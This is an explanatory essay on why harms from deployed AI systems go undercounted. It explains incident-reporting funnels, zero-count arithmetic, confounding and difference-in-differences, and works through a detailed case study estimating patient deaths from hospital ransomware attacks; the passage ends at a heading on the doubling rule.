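# Measuring diffuse and undercounted harms from deployed AI systems

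## Recorded harm, actual harm and diffuse harm

AI systems in everyday use include chatbots, driverless cars, and programs that rank patients by urgency or score loan applicants. Some of these systems hurt people, and the usual way to find out how often is to collect cases. A journalist, court, regulator or company notices that something went wrong and decides that an AI system contributed, and somebody adds the case to a list. Recorded harm is harm that has gone through all of these steps, while actual harm is everything the system caused, including what nobody noticed.

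Recorded harm and actual harm can differ greatly. *Provide Medical Care is in Critical Condition* (2021), a paper from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reported no deaths "directly attributed to hospital cyberattacks". Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, later estimated that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment, raise the death rate among patients already in the hospital by 34–38%.

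### What a low count can mean

A low count may mean that little harm happened, that harm somebody could have seen was never recorded, or that nobody could have recognised the harm because every case looked like a misfortune with an ordinary cause. The remedies differ because a stricter duty to report brings in cases that people recognise and keep to themselves, but not cases that nobody can recognise.

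Medicine offers good evidence on harm that goes unreported. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) took harm events that an earlier study had identified among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, and checked whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded them. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that the hospitals had missed 49% of the events, down from the 86% that HHS OIG reported in 2012. In many cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm or said that they did not normally record such events.

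More cases drop out between internal recording and outside reporting. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 events that hospitals had recorded internally. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, and they reported five. Across both steps, roughly 3 in 100 of all the harm events ended in a required outside report. The sample is small and hospitals had no duty to report most of the events, but anyone who worked only from the outside reports would have greatly underestimated harm in American hospitals.

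Those events took place on wards full of trained staff who keep notes. Many AI systems are used where far fewer trained people are watching and keeping records. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives and get that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definitions. They write that biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively", and that one of the basic faults of raw incident counts is that analysts treat missing data as an absence of harm.

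Recorded harm can also overstate actual harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from people who believed that a chatbot had contributed to mental health harm. The accounts describe potentially severe outcomes, but the researchers had no surveillance data to compare them with. They said the study could not estimate how common such harm is or determine whether the chatbots caused it. With 900 million people using ChatGPT every week, 185 cases could be a small fraction of the total, but some of these people might have become just as ill without a chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded cases as a hard lower bound on the true number, which holds only if the attributions are correct.

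### How fifty deaths can produce a count of zero

Suppose an AI system causes 50 deaths in a year and each death has a 2% chance of being officially attributed to the system. A chance that low can result from a few steps that each miss some cases. For example, a doctor might be able to detect a problem in half the cases, suspect the software in a tenth of those, record the suspicion four times in five, and pass on half of those records. The chance of attribution is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.02.

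Each death has a 98% chance of going unrecorded. If the deaths are independent of one another, the chance that all 50 go unrecorded is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So in more than one such year in three, the official count is zero. The average count is one.

The same arithmetic gives the number of deaths that a count of zero can rule out. At a 2% chance of attribution per death, about 150 deaths have to occur before the chance of recording none falls to one in twenty. At 0.2%, it takes about 1,500. If no observer could recognise a case, the count will be zero however many people die, so it carries no information. A count of zero is less reassuring when the detection rate is lower, and for most AI systems nobody has measured that rate.

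It is generous to assume that each death is attributed independently. Officials may have no category for such a death, in which case they miss every one. If there is a 50% chance that the category exists, and a 4% chance of attributing each death when it does, the average chance of attribution is still 2%. But the chance of recording none of 50 deaths rises from 36% to 56%.

### Diffuse, rare, small and delayed harm

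Diffuse harm is a small increase, spread over many people, in the chance of a bad outcome that also has other causes. For example, *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that clinical algorithms built on past spending data systematically underestimate how ill Black patients are. A patient whom such an algorithm ranks too low may miss out on care and get worse. But sick people get worse for many reasons, and nothing in one patient's file shows that the ranking was the cause.

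A fatal collision involving a driverless car is rare, but it has a victim, a time and a place, and a regulator investigates it. Mengesha and colleagues put it among the incidents most likely to enter a database. At the other end of their scale is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No one affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

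A harm is small when each person loses little. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) counts the time the public spends on hold among the harms of ID.me, a face-identification service that US authorities adopted for unemployment benefits. An hour on hold is a small loss, and the person who suffers it knows what caused it. A diffuse harm, by contrast, can be as severe as death for the person it reaches, because only the increase in risk is small. *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (Lu, 2024) describes harms that take "small and invisible forms" and add up while regulators miss them. Many harms are both small and invisible, but a harm can be one without the other, and of the two properties, invisibility is what prevents harms from being counted.

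ID.me may also have done more serious harm. In the three weeks after its introduction, the number of people receiving benefits fell by 40%. Some of those who stopped receiving them were presumably fraudsters, but Thomas and Bartolo note that nobody knows how many had a genuine claim. In this case the total is known, but not how far it would have fallen without ID.me.

Delayed harm appears long after its cause. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) includes among its examples the damage that overreliance on AI may do to education. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay may discover the harm only years later, at work. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, says that dependency and other harms that build up slowly "rarely produce a discrete reportable event". Delay and diffuseness often go together, as they do in air pollution,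 which Thomas and Bartolo use as a comparison. A single release of waste from a refinery may do little harm, while years of releases do a great deal. A person who then develops asthma cannot tie it to the refinery, because asthma has many causes.

In her study of incidents, Hoffmann required a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. That is a sensible rule for sorting incidents, but she acknowledges that it excludes some harms. It also means that collecting more incidents will not reveal most diffuse harm. Which methods can detect harm from deployed AI systems when no single event shows it?

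### Risk, comparison and chance

Most of the candidates compare groups of people instead of examining individual cases, and they share a few statistical ideas. An invented example illustrates all but one of them. A group of hospitals installs an AI program that decides which patients a doctor sees first. Over the next year, 10,000 patients come to these hospitals and 220 of them die.

Whether the program harmed anyone depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same 10,000 patients without it. Suppose 200 would have died, compared with the 220 who did. Risk is the number of bad outcomes divided by the number of people who could have suffered one, so the risk of death is 2.2% with the program and 2.0% without it. The relative risk is the ratio of the two, or 1.1. The program led to 20 more deaths, but the medical files don't show which of the 220 they were.

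Researchers can't observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it from other people or other times. The most common error is confounding, in which something else affects both who is exposed to the suspected cause and who suffers the outcome. Parikh and colleagues give the example of chatbots and depression, where teenagers prone to depression may be the ones who seek out a chatbot for support.

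A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort an estimate. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 teenagers are prone to depression and have a 20% risk of it this year, while the other 8,000 have a 5% risk. Suppose also that the chatbot has no effect on depression, and that 1,000 of the prone teenagers and 1,000 of the others use it. Among the 2,000 users, 250 (12.5%) become depressed, compared with 550 (about 6.9%) of the 8,000 non-users. The relative risk is therefore 1.8, even though the chatbot has no effect. It drops to 1 if researchers compare prone users with prone non-users, but to do that they must know who was prone beforehand.

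Confounding can hide real harm as well as make harm appear where there is none. In the US survey that Parikh and colleagues use, about 20% of college-educated adults use AI daily, compared with 8% of those without a college education. More educated people also tend to be healthier. A crude comparison of users with non-users could therefore make a product that damages health look harmless, or even beneficial.

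One common way to estimate the counterfactual is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that meets the suspected cause with the change over the same period in a group that does not. *Guide to recent advances in difference-in-differences methodology for population health studies* sets out the classic form as a table of two groups and two periods. For the invented hospitals, with deaths per 10,000 patients:

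| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with the program | 230 | 220 | −10 |
| Hospitals without it | 190 | 160 | −30 |

If the hospitals with the program would otherwise have improved as much as the rest did, their deaths would have fallen by 30 per 10,000 patients, from 230 to 200. They fell by 10, so the estimate is 20 extra deaths per 10,000 patients. Under the same assumption, a manager who looks only at the first row would be wrong to credit the program for the fall in deaths, and a critic who looks only at the second column would be wrong to blame it for all 60 of the additional deaths per 10,000 where it is running.

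The estimate depends on that "if", the assumption that without the program the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption. As *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains, the design accounts for differences between the groups that stay constant over time, such as one set of hospitals always taking sicker patients. A difference that arises midway can bias the estimate. If the hospitals that bought the program also lost half their nurses that year, the effect of losing those nurses would appear in the table as an effect of the software.

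The remaining difficulty is that death counts vary by chance from year to year, even when nothing has changed. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for this variation. If each cell of the table covers 10,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the 20 extra deaths runs from about 35 fewer deaths to about 75 more. With a million patients in each cell and the same death rates, it narrows to between 15 and 25 extra deaths per 10,000.

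The 95% means that if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true value, provided their other assumptions held. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, lists that reading among the common errors and finds that such errors persist even among people with advanced statistical training. The interval also doesn't account for confounding. If outcomes in the two groups of hospitals were already following different trends, even a study of a million patients would give a narrow range around the wrong number.

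An interval from 35 fewer deaths to 75 more is compatible with both a harmless program and a dangerous one. Reporting it as "no effect" would repeat the mistake of the zero count. Narrowing the interval would require records of a great many people's contact with an AI system and what later happened to them. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

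## How deaths from hospital ransomware were estimated

Researchers studying hospital ransomware have the linked records that are missing for AI. Each attack has a date, and hospitals' Medicare bills show which Medicare patients were in the hospital that day and whether they left alive. Neprash and colleagues linked the attack dates to the bills in a 2023 working paper. Before that, officials relied mainly on reports of harm, which amounted to a handful of disputed cases.

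### Two official records without deaths

A ransomware program called WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017 and infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, including many in England's National Health Service (NHS). Officials received no reports of harm to patients, but they had collected little information that could have revealed any. *Investigation* (2018), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, found that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, most of which run hospitals. Five emergency departments sent some patients elsewhere, but nobody recorded how many. NHS England, which coordinated the response, identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the total exceeded 19,000. It told the auditors that it did not plan to find out the actual number.

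The NHS did not count the patients diverted during WannaCry, so there was no list of them to use in checking whether they had come to harm. Joshua Corman, formerly chief strategist of CISA's COVID-19 task force, still said of the attack that "it's impossible people didn't die", in TechTarget's *Studies show ransomware has already caused patient deaths*. He reasoned that attacks delay care and that delays kill patients. A study of US marathons supports the second part of his reasoning. Ambulance journeys took about a third longer on race days, and patients who entered hospital on those days were more likely to die.

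John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, objected in the same article that nobody had conclusively attributed a death to a cyberattack, although he too called the attacks "threat-to-life crimes". Both men can be right, because Corman was making a prediction about a large group of patients, while Riggi was describing what anyone had proved about individual patients. Neither had an estimate of how many people had died.

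### CISA's argument from full intensive care units

CISA reported no directly attributed deaths, but in the same sentence it said that an attacked hospital showed reduced capacity and worse health outcomes, measurable as excess deaths (deaths above the number expected for the period). CISA's task force had reached that view in two steps, neither of which produced a count of deaths at the hospitals concerned.

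The task force first compared a network of hospitals that attackers hit in October 2020 with hospitals outside the network over the following months. After allowing for the date and each hospital's size and type, it found that hospitals in the network were more likely to have crowded intensive care units in the long term. CISA did not name the network, but Becker's Hospital Review identifies it as the UVM Health Network in Burlington, Vermont. In *Statement of Joshua Corman*, Corman (2022) told a Senate committee that the affected hospitals reached dangerous levels of crowding sooner than others in the same state and stayed there longer.

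The second step used national data from March 2020 to January 2021. When more intensive care beds were full, more excess deaths followed two, four and six weeks later. In CISA's model, 75% occupancy across the country was associated with 15,000 excess deaths two weeks later. Corman gave the Senate figures of 18,000 for the same occupancy and 80,000 for completely full units. Members of the task force also published this part of the argument in a journal of the US public health agency, as *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021).

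The inference that attacks lead to deaths assumes that attacks fill intensive care units and that full units lead to deaths. The evidence for the second assumption comes from a period when units filled up across the country because COVID-19 was spreading, and many of the people who died over the next six weeks died of COVID-19. A cyberattack can also keep beds full, since staff who have lost their computers work more slowly, but it does not cause a wave of infections. Applying the national relationship between full units and deaths to a hospital under attack would therefore attribute some of the pandemic's deaths to the attackers. CISA acknowledged in a footnote that crowded intensive care was "not a direct cause of excess deaths" but a marker of broader problems.

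The first step is also weak because it rests on one attack. A local outbreak or nursing shortage that affected this network more than the rest of the state would look the same in the data as an effect of the attack. CISA called its conclusions preliminary and specific to the incident, but also said they probably applied nationwide, without offering further evidence. TechTarget later described the analysis as a comparison of deaths at hospitals with and without attacks. CISA needed that comparison to support its argument but had not published one.

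### A list of attacks and a file of bills

Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, got the idea for such a comparison from an episode of the health policy podcast Tradeoffs, in which a ransom negotiator mentioned that nobody could predict where attackers would get in next. If so, chance determines which patients are in a hospital when an attack begins, and researchers can treat the attacks as something close to an experiment.

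She considered the possibility that the attacks did not harm patients. American hospitals provide a good deal of treatment that does not help patients, so forcing a hospital to do less might do no damage. One earlier study found that people who entered hospital with heart emergencies while many senior cardiologists were away at conferences received less intensive treatment than those admitted at other times, but were no more likely to die.

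The researchers first built a database of attacks by combining data from HackNotice, a company that monitors cyber threats, with the breaches of patient data that health care organisations must report to the US health department. They also searched news coverage and public statements for signs of disruption, such as cancelled operations. The database contains 374 attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021. Of these, 74 involved hospitals, and they affected 163 hospitals because one attack often hits a whole chain. The researchers' Lawfare article, *New Data Quantifies Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Providers*, reports that 70% of attacks in 2021 affected several facilities at once, up from 18% in 2016.

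Attacks that hospitals concealed would be missing from the data, and Michigan Public (2023) reports that victims are still extremely hesitant to come forward. A hospital that concealed an attack could also be counted as unaffected and used for comparison, which would make the two groups more alike and the estimated effect too small.

The researchers used the number Medicare gives each hospital to link the attacks to the bills for every patient in traditional Medicare, where the government pays the hospital directly. Each bill for a hospital stay records whether the patient died there. The hospitals did not have to agree to take part or judge whether the attack had hurt someone, which most of them would have had no reason to investigate.

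### Why the study follows patients who were already there

An attack changes who arrives at a hospital, so comparing people who arrive during an attack with people who arrive at other times can mislead. According to the published abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), patient numbers fall by 17–24% in the first week and recover within three weeks. In the working paper, Neprash and colleagues report that emergency rooms treated 26% fewer patients who came by ambulance. The share of inpatients with a heart attack, stroke or sepsis fell by 1.7 percentage points, or about 12%. If ambulances take the most urgent cases elsewhere, deaths among new arrivals could fall even while care gets worse.

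The researchers therefore concentrated on patients who were already in the hospital when it discovered the attack. These patients had arrived and been admitted before anyone there knew that its systems were about to fail.

Neprash explained the comparison on Tradeoffs with two hypothetical patients, Jose and Gabriel, who enter the same hospital at the same time. Jose leaves before the attack, but Gabriel is still there when it begins, and his doctors can no longer see which drugs he is allergic to. The study includes stays that began in the five weeks before an attack and counts patients as exposed if they were still in the hospital on the day the attack was discovered.

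Gabriel would probably be sicker than Jose even without an attack. Very ill people tend to stay longer, and a patient who stays for 20 days is ten times as likely to be in the hospital on a given date as one who stays for two. To measure this difference, the researchers used the same dates to divide patients at hospitals without an attack into those who had already left and those who were still there. The effect of the attack is how much wider the gap in deaths between the two groups is at attacked hospitals. This is a difference-in-differences design, with patients who left early in place of the "before" period.

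As a regression, with the coefficients written out, the comparison is:

Y = α + γ + β₁·Exposed + β₂·Attacked + β₃·(Exposed × Attacked) + θ·X + ε

Y is 1 if the patient died in the hospital and 0 if not. α is a separate constant for each hospital, which absorbs lasting differences between hospitals, and γ does the same for the day of the week, the month and the year. *Exposed* is 1 for patients still in the hospital on the date of the attack, so β₁ is the extra risk associated with still being there, at any hospital. *Attacked* is 1 for stays at the hospitals under attack, and β₂ captures how those hospitals differed beforehand. The product of the two is 1 only for patients like Gabriel, and its coefficient β₃ is the estimated effect of the attack. X is a set of characteristics of the patient and the stay, such as age, chronic illnesses and use of intensive care, and ε is the variation the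 other terms don't explain.

### Two control groups

Neprash and colleagues published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in 2026. They compared attacked hospitals with two sets of other hospitals. The first set consists of matched hospitals in the same state but in a different hospital market. Staying within the state keeps regulations the same. The set excludes hospitals in the attacked hospital's own market because they take in the patients it turns away. If crowding raised deaths there too, comparing the attacked hospital with them would understate the harm.

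The second set consists of hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. These hospitals share whatever traits make a hospital a target. But most of the attacks came in 2020 and 2021, so the set contains few hospitals for the late attacks.

The online appendix gives the coefficients before and after adjustment for patients' characteristics. The figures below are in percentage points of in-hospital mortality. Each "gap" is the death rate of patients still in hospital on the date minus the rate of those who had already left.

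| Control group | Gap at control hospitals | Gap at attacked hospitals | Difference | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched hospitals, same state | 2.77 | 3.95 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Hospitals attacked later | 2.08 | 3.44 | 1.36 | 1.40 |

As expected, patients who were still in the hospital died more often at both attacked and matched hospitals. Adjusting for age, diagnosis and other recorded characteristics nearly eliminates this gap at the matched hospitals, from 2.77 points to −0.11, but barely changes the estimated effect of the attack. This is good evidence against the objection that the exposed patients died more often simply because they were sicker. Sicker patients at attacked hospitals could explain the result only if they were sicker in ways these characteristics do not reflect.

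An attack could change who goes to intensive care, or how complex a patient's treatment looks on the bill, so adjusting for these characteristics could distort the estimate of the attack's effect. The distortion is probably small, because the estimate is nearly the same without them.

The parallel trends assumption is that, without an attack, the gap would have been equally wide at both groups of hospitals. A local surge of COVID-19 could break that assumption, since it might raise deaths at one hospital but not at others in the state. Criminal groups deliberately targeted health care during the pandemic, although it is less clear that they timed their attacks to local surges. Neprash and colleagues tested ten characteristics of a hospital in the previous week, including its death rate, and found that none predicted when the attack came. With only 74 attacks, that test could miss a modest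 relationship, but surges could explain the result only if they coincided with attacks fairly consistently.

### The size of the effect

Neprash and colleagues estimate that a ransomware attack raised in-hospital mortality by 1.27 percentage points (standard error 0.44) when they used matched hospitals as controls. The average death rate in that sample was 3.74%. When they used hospitals attacked later as controls, the increase was 1.40 points (standard error 0.45) and the average was 3.64%. The 34% and 38% in the abstract are these increases divided by their averages.

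A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.4 to 2.1 points for the first estimate and from 0.5 to 2.3 for the second. In relative terms, the two intervals together span 11% to 63%. The much narrower range of 34–38% shows only how far apart the two estimates of the same effect are, but readers could easily mistake it for the margin of error.

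These intervals are wide, even though the smaller sample has 278,301 hospital stays, because patients in the same attack are not independent observations. They share the attack's severity and their hospital's preparations. The effective sample size for testing whether attacks kill is therefore closer to the number of attacks, 74, than to the number of patients, and the researchers clustered their standard errors by attack to account for this.

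Two of those attacks, on Universal Health Services and the Hackensack health system, were very large. Excluding them lowers the estimates only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, but raises the standard errors to 0.60 and 0.57, so the first estimate is no longer significant at the 5% level. A good part of the statistical confidence in the effect therefore comes from these two attacks.

In the working paper, the researchers looked separately at the 31 attacks in which news coverage mentioned diverted ambulances or delays to scheduled care. The death rate rose by 1.28 to 1.87 percentage points in these attacks, compared with 0.77 to 1.23 points in all attacks. This is what one would expect if disruption kills people, although the differences could be due to chance. The 1.87-point rise is a relative increase of 55%, and the security company blog ThreatDown reported that deaths rise "by up to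 55%" without explaining that this figure applied to the worst attacks and to one of two control groups. Among Black patients, the increase was 2.20 to 2.27 points. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that overstretched hospitals fail Black patients more than others.

The effect is large, but Neprash and colleagues consider it comparable to the increases in deaths that an older study found during nursing strikes in New York. Those strikes also left hospitals short of capacity.

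### From percentage points to a death toll

The best-known estimate from this research is that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. SecureWorld (2024) repeats it but credits the wrong paper, the same research group's earlier catalogue of attacks, which did not estimate deaths. The estimate matches the smaller effects in the 2023 working paper, which were 0.77 points with the same-state controls and 1.23 points with hospitals attacked later as controls.

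The smaller of those two effects had a P value of 0.07, meaning that if attacks had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about 7 of 100 such studies. This evidence is suggestive but misses the usual threshold of 5 in 100. In the published version, the same-state estimate rose from 0.77 to 1.27 points. A major change between the two versions was the choice of controls. The working paper used all the other hospitals in the state outside the local market, while the published version used a matched subset, which cut the sample from 1.7 million stays to 278,301. The matched hospitals are closer in size to the attacked ones, and fewer of them are small rural hospitals. The increase in the estimate is about one standard error, so a defensible change of controls shifted the result about as much as chance typically would.

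A death toll is an effect multiplied by a number of patients, so dividing the toll by the effect recovers how many patients the researchers must have had in mind:

42 ÷ 0.0077 ≈ 5,450

67 ÷ 0.0123 ≈ 5,450

The two results agree, which suggests that the researchers multiplied both effects by the same number of exposed patients. That number, back-calculated from their results, is roughly 5,500. It is at least plausible, since it comes to about 33 patients at each of the 163 hospitals. The average attacked hospital admitted some 3,300 traditional Medicare patients in 2019, or nine a day, so 33 patients is a little under four days' worth of admissions.

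That number makes it possible to calculate margins of error for the death toll. The table applies each version's estimates to 5,450 patients. For the published version, this assumes that the number of exposed patients stayed the same, though it may have been slightly lower.

| Version and control group | Effect (percentage points) | Extra deaths | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, same state | 0.77 | 42 | 3 fewer to 87 more |
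| Working paper, attacked later | 1.23 | 67 | 17 to 117 more |
| Published, matched, same state | 1.27 | 69 | 22 to 116 more |
| Published, attacked later | 1.40 | 76 | 28 to 124 more |

The range of 42 to 67 deaths, like the 34–38% range, reflects the difference between two methods' results. The statistical uncertainty is several times as wide. Using the published estimates would raise the estimated toll to around 70 or 75 deaths. Those estimates make a toll of zero unlikely but are compatible with anything from about 20 to 120 deaths.

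Even the highest of the four central estimates amounts to less than half a death per attacked hospital. A hospital could not have detected an effect that small by reviewing its own mortality figures after an attack. Detecting it required combining data from dozens of attacks over six years.

The same arithmetic suggests a lower relative risk. SecureWorld explains the result as a rise from about three deaths per 100 patients to four. Three per 100 is roughly the average for everyone in the sample, most of whom had gone home before the attack. The patients still in hospital on the date of the attack were sicker. Four days' worth of admissions out of five weeks' worth implies that they made up about one in nine of the sample. If so, their death rate without an attack would have been around 6%. An increase of 1.27 or 1.40 percentage points is then a rise of a fifth to a quarter, so the relative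 risk is nearer 1.2 than 1.35. The number of extra deaths stays the same, because it depends only on the percentage points.

About five in six of the exposed patients who died would therefore have died anyway. Of 5,450 exposed patients, somewhat more than 300 would have died without any attack. A doctor who attributed each death to the patient's illness would usually have been right.

If the effect is real, the estimated toll is below the true national total because it leaves out many patients. It excludes older people who get their Medicare coverage through private insurers, and people under 65 unless they qualify for Medicare through disability or kidney failure. It also excludes everyone who arrived after an attack began. In the working paper, in-hospital mortality rose by 0.43 to 0.54 points among patients who entered attacked hospitals in the first week, but Neprash and colleagues treat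 this result with more caution because hospitals were sending some patients elsewhere by then. The data also end in 2021, so the toll omits later deaths.

### Deaths in hospital and deaths within a month

In the working paper, the researchers found an increase in deaths in the hospital but "no similar increase" in deaths within 30 days, wherever they happened.

Suppose a dying patient is due to move to a hospice on Tuesday and would have died there on Friday. With its systems down, the hospital cannot arrange the transfer, and the patient dies on the ward instead. In-hospital deaths rise by one, but deaths within 30 days do not change. The attack may have made the patient's last days worse, but it did not cause the death. An attack might also lead to a missed infection that kills a very frail patient two weeks before the underlying disease would have. The attack caused that death, but the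 30-day figure still does not change if the patient would have died within the 30 days anyway.

If attacks mainly killed people who would otherwise have recovered, both measures should rise by about the same number of percentage points. They did not. In each of the working paper's comparisons, the estimate for 30-day deaths is between a fifth and just over a quarter of the estimate for in-hospital deaths:

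| Attacks and control group | Rise in in-hospital deaths (points) | Rise in 30-day deaths (points) | Standard error of the 30-day figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks, same state | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| All attacks, attacked later | 1.23 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Severe attacks, same state | 1.28 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Severe attacks, attacked later | 1.87 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Taken at face value, the estimates in the first two rows would reduce the toll from between 42 and 67 deaths to between 9 and 16. The agreement across rows is weaker evidence than it seems, because they largely reuse the same patients. The standard errors are also large. The 95% confidence interval in the first row runs from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 1.2, which includes both zero and the full 0.77-point rise. The 30-day result is therefore compatible with the in-hospital deaths having merely been moved or brought forward,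 but it doesn't establish that they were.

The working paper defines the 30-day period inconsistently. In the text, the period runs from the patient's discharge, but in the notes to the tables it runs from admission. If it runs from admission, a patient who entered the hospital three weeks before the attack would be followed for only nine days after it began. A later death would not count, which could hide a real effect.

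The abstract and appendix of the published version report effects only on in-hospital deaths, which does not settle the matter. A note under one of the appendix tables still describes 30-day mortality and readmissions, but the table has no columns for them. Medicare's files include dates of death for people who die after leaving hospital, so an estimate could follow every exposed patient for 60 or 90 days from the day of the attack. That would separate deaths that cut lives short by years from deaths that only shifted by a few days or happened in a different place. Until such an estimate exists, the safest reading is that attacks probably raise the number of people who die in the hospital, but that the number of lives lost over a longer period is much less certain.

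### What happened at neighbouring hospitals

Although only about 4% of American hospitals suffered a ransomware attack between 2016 and 2021, Neprash and colleagues estimate that the attacks affected one in four hospital markets. The total number of emergency visits in those markets did not change during an attack, so neighbouring hospitals must have taken nearly all the patients that the attacked hospitals turned away.

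A ransomware attack on four San Diego hospitals in 2021 lasted a month. Physicians at two nearby emergency departments compared their records from before, during and after the attack. The American Hospital Association (2023) summarises the results as more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases, and Riggi coined the phrase "ransomware blast radius" for the wider disruption. According to EconoFact's *The Cybersecurity Threat Ailing Healthcare* (2024), the number of people who left without seeing a doctor almost doubled.

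Other attacks seem to have had milder effects on average. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) covers disruptive attacks in California from 2014 to 2020. It cites the earlier study's finding that emergency visits rose 15% near the four attacked facilities. Across the California attacks, the increase at nearby hospitals peaked at 7.1% in the third week, according to the news summary *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware*. Admissions to the nearby hospitals did not change significantly.

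Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients who were already in neighbouring hospitals, although crowding of this kind ought to cause some deaths. In-hospital mortality rose by 0.13 percentage points (standard error 0.15) at hospitals in the same market as the attacked hospital, and by 0.03 points (standard error 0.46) at the hospital nearest to it.

The two sets of findings concern different people. An overflowing emergency department may hardly affect patients who are already on a ward. The people at risk are those in the ambulances and the waiting room. The working paper also found no increase in deaths among patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals during the first week. However, a study of inpatient stays cannot count the death of somebody who left the waiting room and died at home, because that person was never admitted.

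The estimate for neighbouring hospitals is also consistent with considerable harm, because they treat so many more patients. Suppose they had ten times as many Medicare patients as the attacked hospitals, or 54,500. A true rise of 0.13 percentage points would then mean about 70 deaths, as many as at the attacked hospitals. A rise that small would have been indistinguishable from chance in this study. When the same total harm is spread across more hospitals, the increase at each one is smaller and harder to detect.

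Later work has mostly studied other outcomes. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* uses the same database and Medicare claims to examine patient volume and revenue in places where the next hospital may be far away. In July 2026 the University of Minnesota announced another project, led by Neprash, on rural hospitals and hospitals that serve many poor patients. The project is meant to "quantify the damage that ransomware attacks cause" and to find ways of keeping patients safe during attacks (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

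## Why the review of individual cases can find no deaths

Even if ransomware attacks killed about 70 Medicare patients over six years, a reviewer could read every patient's medical file, reason correctly about each one and still attribute no deaths to the attacks. Attribution means deciding whether a particular event caused a particular death. Courts and hospital review boards do it routinely, and a count like CISA's depends on it.

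### A quarter of the deaths and a count of zero

The attributable fraction is the share of bad outcomes among exposed people that is in excess of what would have happened without the exposure. It follows from the relative risk:

attributable fraction = 1 − (1 ÷ relative risk)

Neprash and colleagues estimated a 34–38% rise in deaths. That is a relative risk of 1.34 to 1.38, so the attributable fraction is 25–28%.

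Suppose a reviewer has the files of 400 patients who were in a hospital when an attack began and died there. That is roughly the number of deaths implied by the study's estimates. On the published percentages, at least 100 of the 400 are excess deaths. The argument that the reviewer will find none of them goes as follows:

1. The reviewer attributes a death to the attack only if the attack more likely than not caused it, meaning that the probability is above 50%.
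2. The attack caused a death if the patient would otherwise have left the hospital alive.
3. By that definition, the attack caused about a quarter of the deaths.
4. Nothing in the files distinguishes those deaths from the others.
5. Each death therefore has a probability of about 25%, the reviewer answers "no" 400 times, and the total is zero.

Answering "no" every time is right for 300 of the 400 patients, and no other rule would let the reviewer get more right with the same information. But the 100 errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel out when someone adds up the answers.

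A quarter is probably too high, because the exposed patients were sicker than the average patient in the study. If about 6% of them would have died anyway, the attributable fraction is 17–19%, or about 70 of the 400 deaths. With a lower fraction, the reviewer has even more reason to answer "no" in each case.

As attacks become deadlier, the reviewer's count also stays at zero until the relative risk passes two, when the attributable fraction passes 50%, and then jumps to include every death. About 330 of these patients would have died without any attack. If attacks killed another 300, the count would still be zero. If they killed 340, the reviewer would attribute all 670 deaths to the attacks, about twice the true number.

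Reviewing individual cases works better when the relative risk is very high. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for US judges, puts the relative risk of lung cancer from smoking at about 10, so a reviewer who blamed smoking for every smoker's lung cancer would be wrong in only about one case in ten.

Adding up probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers gives the right total. If the probability is 17.5% for each of 400 deaths, the total is 70. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) describes a compensation scheme Senator Orrin Hatch proposed on this principle, in which every exposed patient with the disease would receive the full award multiplied by the attributable fraction. But the 17.5% comes from comparing groups of patients, so reading the files adds nothing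 to the estimate unless they contain something that distinguishes some deaths from others.

### The doubling rule in court

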